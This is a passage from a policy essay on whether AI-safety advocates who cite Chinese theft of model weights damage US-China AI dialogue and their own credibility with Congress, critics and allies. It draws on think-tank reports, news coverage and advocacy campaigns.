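Talks went ahead soon after the loudest accusations, but that does not show that accusations are harmless, because nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 without the advisory. The two sides might have agreed to test models together, or the outcome might have been the same.

Other events were also pushing the governments together. Alarm over Mythos may have outweighed the damage from the accusations. If so, the same accusations could wreck talks in a calmer year. The two leaders also wanted good relations in general. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the first AI dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. If it still does, the AI talks may depend more on trade and Taiwan than on what Americans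 say about AI.

The prospect of talks could also have influenced the accusation. Reporters knew by July that talks were likely in September (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)), so American officials could have timed the advisory to gain leverage or to reassure critics at home. There is no public evidence that they did, but if they did, we can learn little from the advisory about how accusations affect talks.

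Talks can also stall for bureaucratic reasons unrelated to espionage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies that can evaluate models and follow up on what leaders agree, because without them a summit "produces a channel rather than a process".

The critics' strongest claim comes from an essay in the Cairo Review, which argues that American policy toward China has blocked progress on an international safety framework. But the essay mainly criticizes chip controls, and it appeared before the 2026 agreements. The Geneva talks support its argument about chips. Critics need to show how accusations of theft would harm talks on AI safety.

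### When safety research looks like a leak

Officials worried about theft may start to see every technical exchange as another way for secrets to leak. They would have some reason to. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that much safety research has other uses. A test of whether a model can hack could help a developer train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers short of chips.

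RAND therefore suggests that American experts mostly discuss nontechnical subjects with their Chinese counterparts, such as how to manage risks, report incidents or run a safety institute. It thinks the Americans might learn something about incident reporting, which China's AI regulations already require. Worrying about leaks does make the talks less useful, because the nontechnical subjects leave out much of what would make a dangerous model safer. But the worry comes from the overlap between safety and capability, and a careful official would have it even if advocates never mentioned China.

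### Chinese researchers in American companies

Suspicion can also fall on people. The best-known case is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic in September 2025 after about a year and joined Google DeepMind. (Another researcher whose name is spelled the same way in English left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) That month Anthropic had barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using its models, partly to prevent distillation, and had called China an adversarial nation. Yao wrote on his website that the company's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave, and that he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with them.

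Yao's account is unusually direct evidence that this language can help lead a researcher to leave a safety-minded company. But it describes only one resignation, most of his reasons were unrelated to the language, and he moved to another American company. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which temporarily cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models, affected far more people, though no accusation of theft prompted it.

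The connection with diplomacy is less direct. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how concern about catastrophic AI risks spread in China. A small group of scientists took it up in the late 2010s, and it gained standing when prominent Chinese experts attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If suspicion had kept those experts away, Chinese officials might have heard from fewer people in China that the danger was real. Restrictions on researchers could slowly do this kind of damage, and it would not show up in a list of summits.

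### The fear of looking weak

American officials who negotiate with China have to defend the result at home. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw AI as a race with one winner. Sullivan said Chinese officials were similarly suspicious and naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

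The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favors talks and crisis channels but warns against enforceable limits, because a country that restrains its own companies gives others time to catch up. Accusations of theft make this objection more persuasive, since people might expect a government that steals to cheat on a treaty too. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump also dislikes regulation at home, so fear of Chinese cheating is hardly needed to explain his rejection.

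Accusing China in public might also make it easier for an official to negotiate, because he is then harder to call soft. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Texas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Eight days later he offered to discuss shared risks. His remark in Texas also implied that America could talk without losing its lead, though he may not have had either advantage in mind.

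### How Chinese officials and experts read American security

China's commerce ministry objected to the advisory, calling distillation a common and neutral technique. It said American companies had used distillation on Chinese models and accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony". The foreign ministry rejected what it called unfounded accusations and smears, but also called for more cooperation. Two weeks later, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

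These are official statements, and a government preparing for a summit has reasons to sound open to talks. Xiao Qian, who helps run two institutes on security and AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave a fuller account in April in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao argues that Washington has moved from worrying about AI safety to worrying about strategic competition, and increasingly mixes the two. As a result, Xiao says, the largest American companies decide, in the name of security, who may use advanced AI. Xiao asks how the world can keep "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion".

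This is close to what the securitization critics predicted. It matters for advocates that a Chinese expert who wants cooperation has trouble telling American safety policy from an attempt to hold China back. Still, Xiao concludes that dialogue has become both harder and more urgent, and the complaint is about restricted access rather than security. Protecting a company's servers against every thief doesn't restrict lawful users in China or anywhere else, but export controls and bans on Chinese customers do. Advocates who ask only for better security give Beijing less to object to, provided they don't describe it as part of a campaign to keep China behind.

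Leaving China out of the argument would not remove the suspicion entirely. In mid-September, when American AI companies cited a shared danger in calling for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry also pushed back and warned against "fear-mongering". Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators already expected more American controls whatever happened at the summit, and thought these would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, traces the rivalry to the technology itself. ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about competition and their own political control, and DeepSeek's success later alarmed Americans.

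### Could better security make agreement easier?

Supporters of weight security can answer their critics by arguing that it would make talks with China easier. A government that fears losing its best models will keep foreign experts away from them, but it can let those experts see more if it trusts its defenses. On this view, Washington would be more willing to discuss how to test or control a dangerous model if it knew that no one at the talks could steal a copy.

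Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. According to RAND, the United States shared this technology even with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. It did not share it with China or Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favor sharing, and RAND blames this partly on the lack of earlier contact between experts. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if they were safer.

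RAND uses the case to argue for engaging Chinese experts early. It does not argue that secure laboratories make agreement easier, and the example of the locks does not show this either, because the United States was sharing a safety device whose value did not depend on how well it guarded its own bombs. The closest equivalent in AI would be sharing methods for guarding weights with China, so that criminals could not steal a dangerous Chinese model.

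How much security would help depends on what the two sides want to share. The risks in the table's second and third rows come from RAND, and the other entries are judgments.

| What they might share | What could leak | Would securing the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting incidents | Very little | Hardly, since there is little to protect |
| A test of hacking ability | A way to train models to hack | No |
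| Research on how models work internally | Ideas for more efficient models | No |
| A joint test of a closed model | The weights, and some capability through distillation | Yes, if the developer also limits the visitors' questions |
| Hardware for guarding weights | How the guard works, including any flaws | It would give each side less to fear from thieves |

The argument therefore works for joint tests and for the inspections a treaty on weight custody would need, but not for most technical research. In that research the secret is the idea itself, and securing the weights doesn't protect an idea that an expert has explained.

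*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the danger depends on the subject. It says research on shared protocols and on verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping its promises) might be suitable for cooperation. Both are useful mainly when two countries adopt them together, so neither side gains much by keeping its work secret.

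It is harder to decide whether the two countries should cooperate on tests of dangerous abilities. The Carnegie Endowment wants the two governments to start with these tests, much as car companies share standards for crash tests. RAND's warning about hacking tests is a reason not to. As a compromise, the governments could agree on which dangers to test for and how strictly, while each country kept its test questions to itself. The two countries may need less help from each other than either government assumes. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

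Helping China protect its models would still pose two problems. American spies presumably want Chinese models to be easy to watch, and better security would make that harder. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so for now they have less to protect and less reason to want such a deal.

### Channels outside government

Experts can keep talking when officials do not. In a "Track 2" dialogue nobody speaks for a government, while a "Track 1.5" dialogue includes both officials and outsiders. A Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on August 25, 2026 covered cooperation on AI, among other subjects, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Sullivan argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that unofficial talks are valuable but cannot replace official ones, because only governments can make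 commitments for their countries.

American experts also have a Chinese counterpart to talk to. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues found that its main role was to represent China abroad. Unlike the American and British safety institutes, it did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Beijing may have backed it mostly to gain a voice in international discussions.

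The network appeared weeks after Americans began accusing DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models, so the accusations did not prevent it. Singer and colleagues expected its dealings with the United States to suffer from hawkish attitudes in both countries, the Trump administration's preference for opportunity over safety, and doubts about the future of America's own institute. Advocates who call China a thief may add to the hawkishness, but they have little to do with the other obstacles.

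Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on the two militaries' regular meetings about safety at sea to argue that such dialogues can last when they are held on a schedule, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something useful. The new incident channel could meet those conditions, and stolen weights would be a sensible subject for it. If criminals copied a dangerous model from a company in Shanghai, Washington would want to know within hours, and Beijing would want the same warning about a theft in San Francisco. But neither government is likely to give that warning if it expects the other to treat it as a sign of weakness or respond with an accusation.

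## Whether the argument costs advocates credibility

Advocates who lead with Chinese theft could also lose trust at home. A Senate staffer might feel tricked on learning that a group fears runaway AI far more than Chinese spies, and people who dislike hostility toward China might refuse to work with the group. To document such a loss, a critic would need to find someone who trusted the advocates, learned how or why they used the argument, and then trusted them less. Many people have attacked safety groups in print, but most of them never trusted those groups.

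### Nvidia and the White House

In September 2025 the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, called it an "America First amendment". Nvidia, which could have made as much as $50 billion from selling AI chips to China over the next year, portrayed the bill as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", according to The New York Times (2025). Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quotes the company calling Biden's AI diffusion rule, which had covered model weights as well as chips, "doomer science fiction".

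The act's supporters argued for it in terms meant to appeal to the administration. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would be a win for American competitiveness and national security. In November, White House officials urged Congress to reject it despite what Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described as its "America first" framing.

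Representative Brian Mast, a Republican and a China hawk, faced similar attacks in January 2026 over a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and David Sacks endorsed a post suggesting that it would undermine Trump, according to Axios (2026). An unnamed White House ally called Mast "Huawei's Employee of the Month". Mast did not back down. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that two posts attacking the bill contained the same odd typo, which suggests a shared source, though there was no direct evidence that anyone had paid for them.

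Banks and Mast are China hawks rather than safety advocates, so these attacks are poor evidence that tactical framing makes people trust advocates less. They do show that talking about China doesn't shield people from attack when they threaten chip sales. Nvidia would presumably not object to a rule that didn't reduce its sales, and a rule about securing weights need not do so.

Sacks made a broader complaint in November 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". As Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors linked to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy. Sacks thought the effect of this funding showed in a poll in which 83% of respondents in China believed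 AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The funding is real, but the poll doesn't show what effect it had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers the donors talk about. Sacks also has his own interests as a venture capitalist, and he has equated calls for more safety measures with abandoning the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). An advocate could answer the charge about money by telling every office who funds the group. That might reassure a staffer who had heard the charge, but Sacks would probably accept only groups that stopped asking for regulation.

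The administration did change its view of the models themselves. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), it was treating some frontier systems as a national security risk, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions over "industrial-scale distillation attacks". Nvidia's chief executive still dismissed "science fiction" fears about AI. Officials evidently didn't need to trust safety groups to believe that China was copying American models.

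### Critics on the left

Left-wing critics accuse some of the same people of being too hostile to China. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), by Jacob Davis, criticizes longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future and therefore to preventing human extinction. Davis wrote that they had been "quietly pressing the White House" for years to take a more aggressive line on China, and that they were key players in the chip controls of October 2022. Davis's examples included Saif Khan, who had repeatedly called for such controls while at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, before joining the National Security Council. Davis's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in Jacobin the following year, accused the movement of casting AI development "as the new arms race".

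Effective altruists conceded some of this. One commenter in *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of the first article, agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls and worried about rising tension with China, but denied that the controls had devastated supply chains. Others argued over whether Eric Schmidt, another of Davis's examples, was a longtermist. WIRED's reporting on the controls, which Transformer cites, also supports Davis on CSET's role.

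Davis objected to the policy itself, so gentler wording would not have helped. Limits on chip sales hold China back however an advocate describes them. A critic like Davis might still accept a rule to protect weights from all thieves, if it came from a group that wasn't also campaigning to slow China down.

Kerry McInerney objects to the language itself in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024), which draws on American coverage of the "AI arms race" collected through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023. Writers and officials often presented the race as a clash between civilizations and blurred the line between the Chinese state and people of Chinese descent. McInerney sees a precedent in the 1982 murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American. Two men, one of them a laid-off autoworker, beat him to death because they blamed him for competition from Japan. A more recent example is the China Initiative,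 which the Justice Department started in 2018 to fight economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

McInerney's study is a close reading of selected articles, so it can't show how common such language is, and it didn't measure whether readers lost trust in anyone. McInerney accepts criticism of the Chinese government's abuses as legitimate but asks writers to distinguish the government from Chinese people, which is easy to do. An advocate can say that Chinese intelligence officers might steal a model, rather than that "the Chinese" will, and can oppose screening staff by nationality.

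Yao Shunyu's resignation from Anthropic comes closer to a documented loss of trust. He had trusted the company enough to work there, and he cited its statements about China as part of his reason for leaving. But he was objecting to the statements themselves rather than to a hidden motive for making them.

### Allies among national security conservatives

No China hawk in Congress appears to have complained publicly that safety advocates used the threat of stolen weights to win support for something else. The nearest case, which involves a different policy, is Humans First, a campaign for careful regulation of AI that grew out of a project set up by the Center for AI Safety. In March 2026 it brought left-wing and right-wing activists together in New York. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group led by Amy Kremer, an ally of Trump.

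The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that these origins made some of Trump's allies suspect "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy donors that poses as a popular movement. The publisher Jordan Schachtel compared the group to a product in a new wrapper. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, still signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

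Other conservatives are gathering material that could make hawks feel used. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claims that effective altruists hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, its president, Buzzetti, says that 99.8% of political donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats, and offers to brief policymakers. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. It also noted that hawks and effective altruists both tend to favor export controls. A hawk who read the article might feel deceived or just conclude that the two groups agree.

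Some conservatives have resisted the label "AI doomer". The American Conservative complained that Nvidia was applying it even to critics who were nationalist conservatives like Oren Cass, who are "anything but". Conservatives also have their own reasons to distrust AI companies, including child safety, jobs and religious belief, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. An advocate may be able to appeal to one of these concerns without mentioning China.

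The best-known warning about these allies is Leicht's prediction in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after Vice President JD Vance had disavowed AI safety at the Paris summit. Some advocates hoped to rename their cause AI security. Leicht thought Congress would notice if the new head of AI security made the same demands as the old head of AI safety, since anyone can look up a person's position on SB 1047. That advocate would then have to explain the difference, and the answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". Leicht wants advocates to give up some of their old demands. He wrote that adding secure data centers and strict export controls to those demands had not removed the movement's political baggage.

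Hawks can want weights secured for their own reasons, so Leicht's warning applies mostly to what an advocate asks for next. A staffer who helps pass a rule against Chinese theft and is then asked to support pausing American AI has good reason to question the motive for the first request. The Humans First letter counts a little against Leicht, because in it Trump loyalists endorsed government approval of new models, which safety advocates had wanted for years.

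An advocate can also lose a hawk's trust by getting the facts wrong. Anyone who told a staffer in 2025 that Linwei Ding had spied for Beijing now has to explain why a judge found too little evidence that he had. The staffer can check that claim far more easily than how an advocate privately ranks the dangers.

Safety groups could measure how much their motives matter to these allies by giving the same briefing on theft to two randomly chosen sets of congressional offices. They could tell one set at the start, and the other at the end, that they fear uncontrolled AI more than theft. If fewer offices in the second set agreed to another meeting, advocates would know that late disclosure makes offices less willing to meet them again.

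### People inside the safety field

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign that ControlAI runs in legislatures, thinks safety groups have hidden their main concern for a decade. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026), he argues that most legislators have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, because policy groups are afraid of sounding extreme. An advocate has to get a legislator's attention, then inform, persuade and move them to act. Alfour says persuasion is the easiest of these steps, since legislators already want everyone to stay alive. He told a critic that it is "bad and dishonest" for people at policy groups who believe in extinction risk not to make this abundantly clear. He doesn't single out Chinese theft, but his criticism applies to an advocate who believes in extinction risk and talks to Congress only about theft.

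Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. By March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). About half of the British lawmakers briefed become supporters, according to the same report. Alfour's figures suggest nearly three-quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the report unless some supporters signed without a briefing.

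One reader counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The other signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader searched for statements on AI by five of the 35, chosen at random, and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* is more favorable, although getting legislators to sign is much easier than getting a law passed. It compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and judged further funding to be among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI.

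These results are good evidence against advocates who say that politicians won't listen to talk of extinction. An American congressional roundtable on AI in April 2026 also turned to members' existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). The British results don't show that plain speech works better than the China argument, because nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers about theft. British legislators may also feel less pressure than American ones to beat China.

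ControlAI also uses the language of security. Its impact report says that its British supporters recognize superintelligence as a "national security threat". Superintelligence is the danger the group fears most, so it won't have to explain later why it emphasized a different one.

ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, and Habryka, a prominent commenter on AI safety forums, called that campaign misleading. He guessed that the group had run it in bad faith, mostly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said the arguments were on the campaign's website. At least one person in the field has therefore distrusted a group over an argument he took to be tactical, although that argument was about deepfakes rather than China.

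Alfour says that practical compromises may be justified once every politician has heard about extinction risk. Until then, an advocate could probably satisfy him by raising theft and extinction in the same meeting. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by someone who runs a think tank, suggests why the order might matter. It complains that although Anthropic's Fable 5 won policymakers' attention in 2026, they were "still worried about the wrong risks".

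### Are the motives already public?

Advocates can reply that they never hid their motives. *Making a conservative case for alignment* said openly that concern about Chinese theft of intellectual property had helped convince policymakers that the problem was urgent. Davis built much of the case in Jacobin from public documents.

Davis nevertheless called the influence quiet. In the same year, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" by funding more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in key congressional offices. Publishing a motive on a forum is a fair defense against the charge of secrecy, but it does little to reassure a staffer who has never seen the forum and first hears about the motive from an opposing lobbyist. Public advice to stress national security may even make this worse,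 because the lobbyist can show it to the staffer.

### Would these critics attack any framing?

Critics accuse safety advocates of opposite things. Jacobin accuses them of starting a cold war with China. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, accuses them of wanting to surrender. Speaking plainly about extinction doesn't prevent such attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's "existential threat", tech industry allies criticized him for including two Chinese scholars, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

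Some of these critics want changes that advocates could make while still telling senators that China might steal a model. McInerney asks for more careful wording, Leicht for a real change in what advocates demand, and Alfour for a plain statement of what advocates fear. Nvidia and Sacks, however, would probably oppose any rule that limited chip sales or slowed companies down, whatever reason advocates gave.

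The choice of argument also affects which attacks work. Once an advocate has made China the reason for a rule, opponents can say that the rule helps China, as Loomer said of Mast's bill. Mast could answer by pointing to his record as a China hawk, but a safety group that had only recently taken up the issue would find that much harder.
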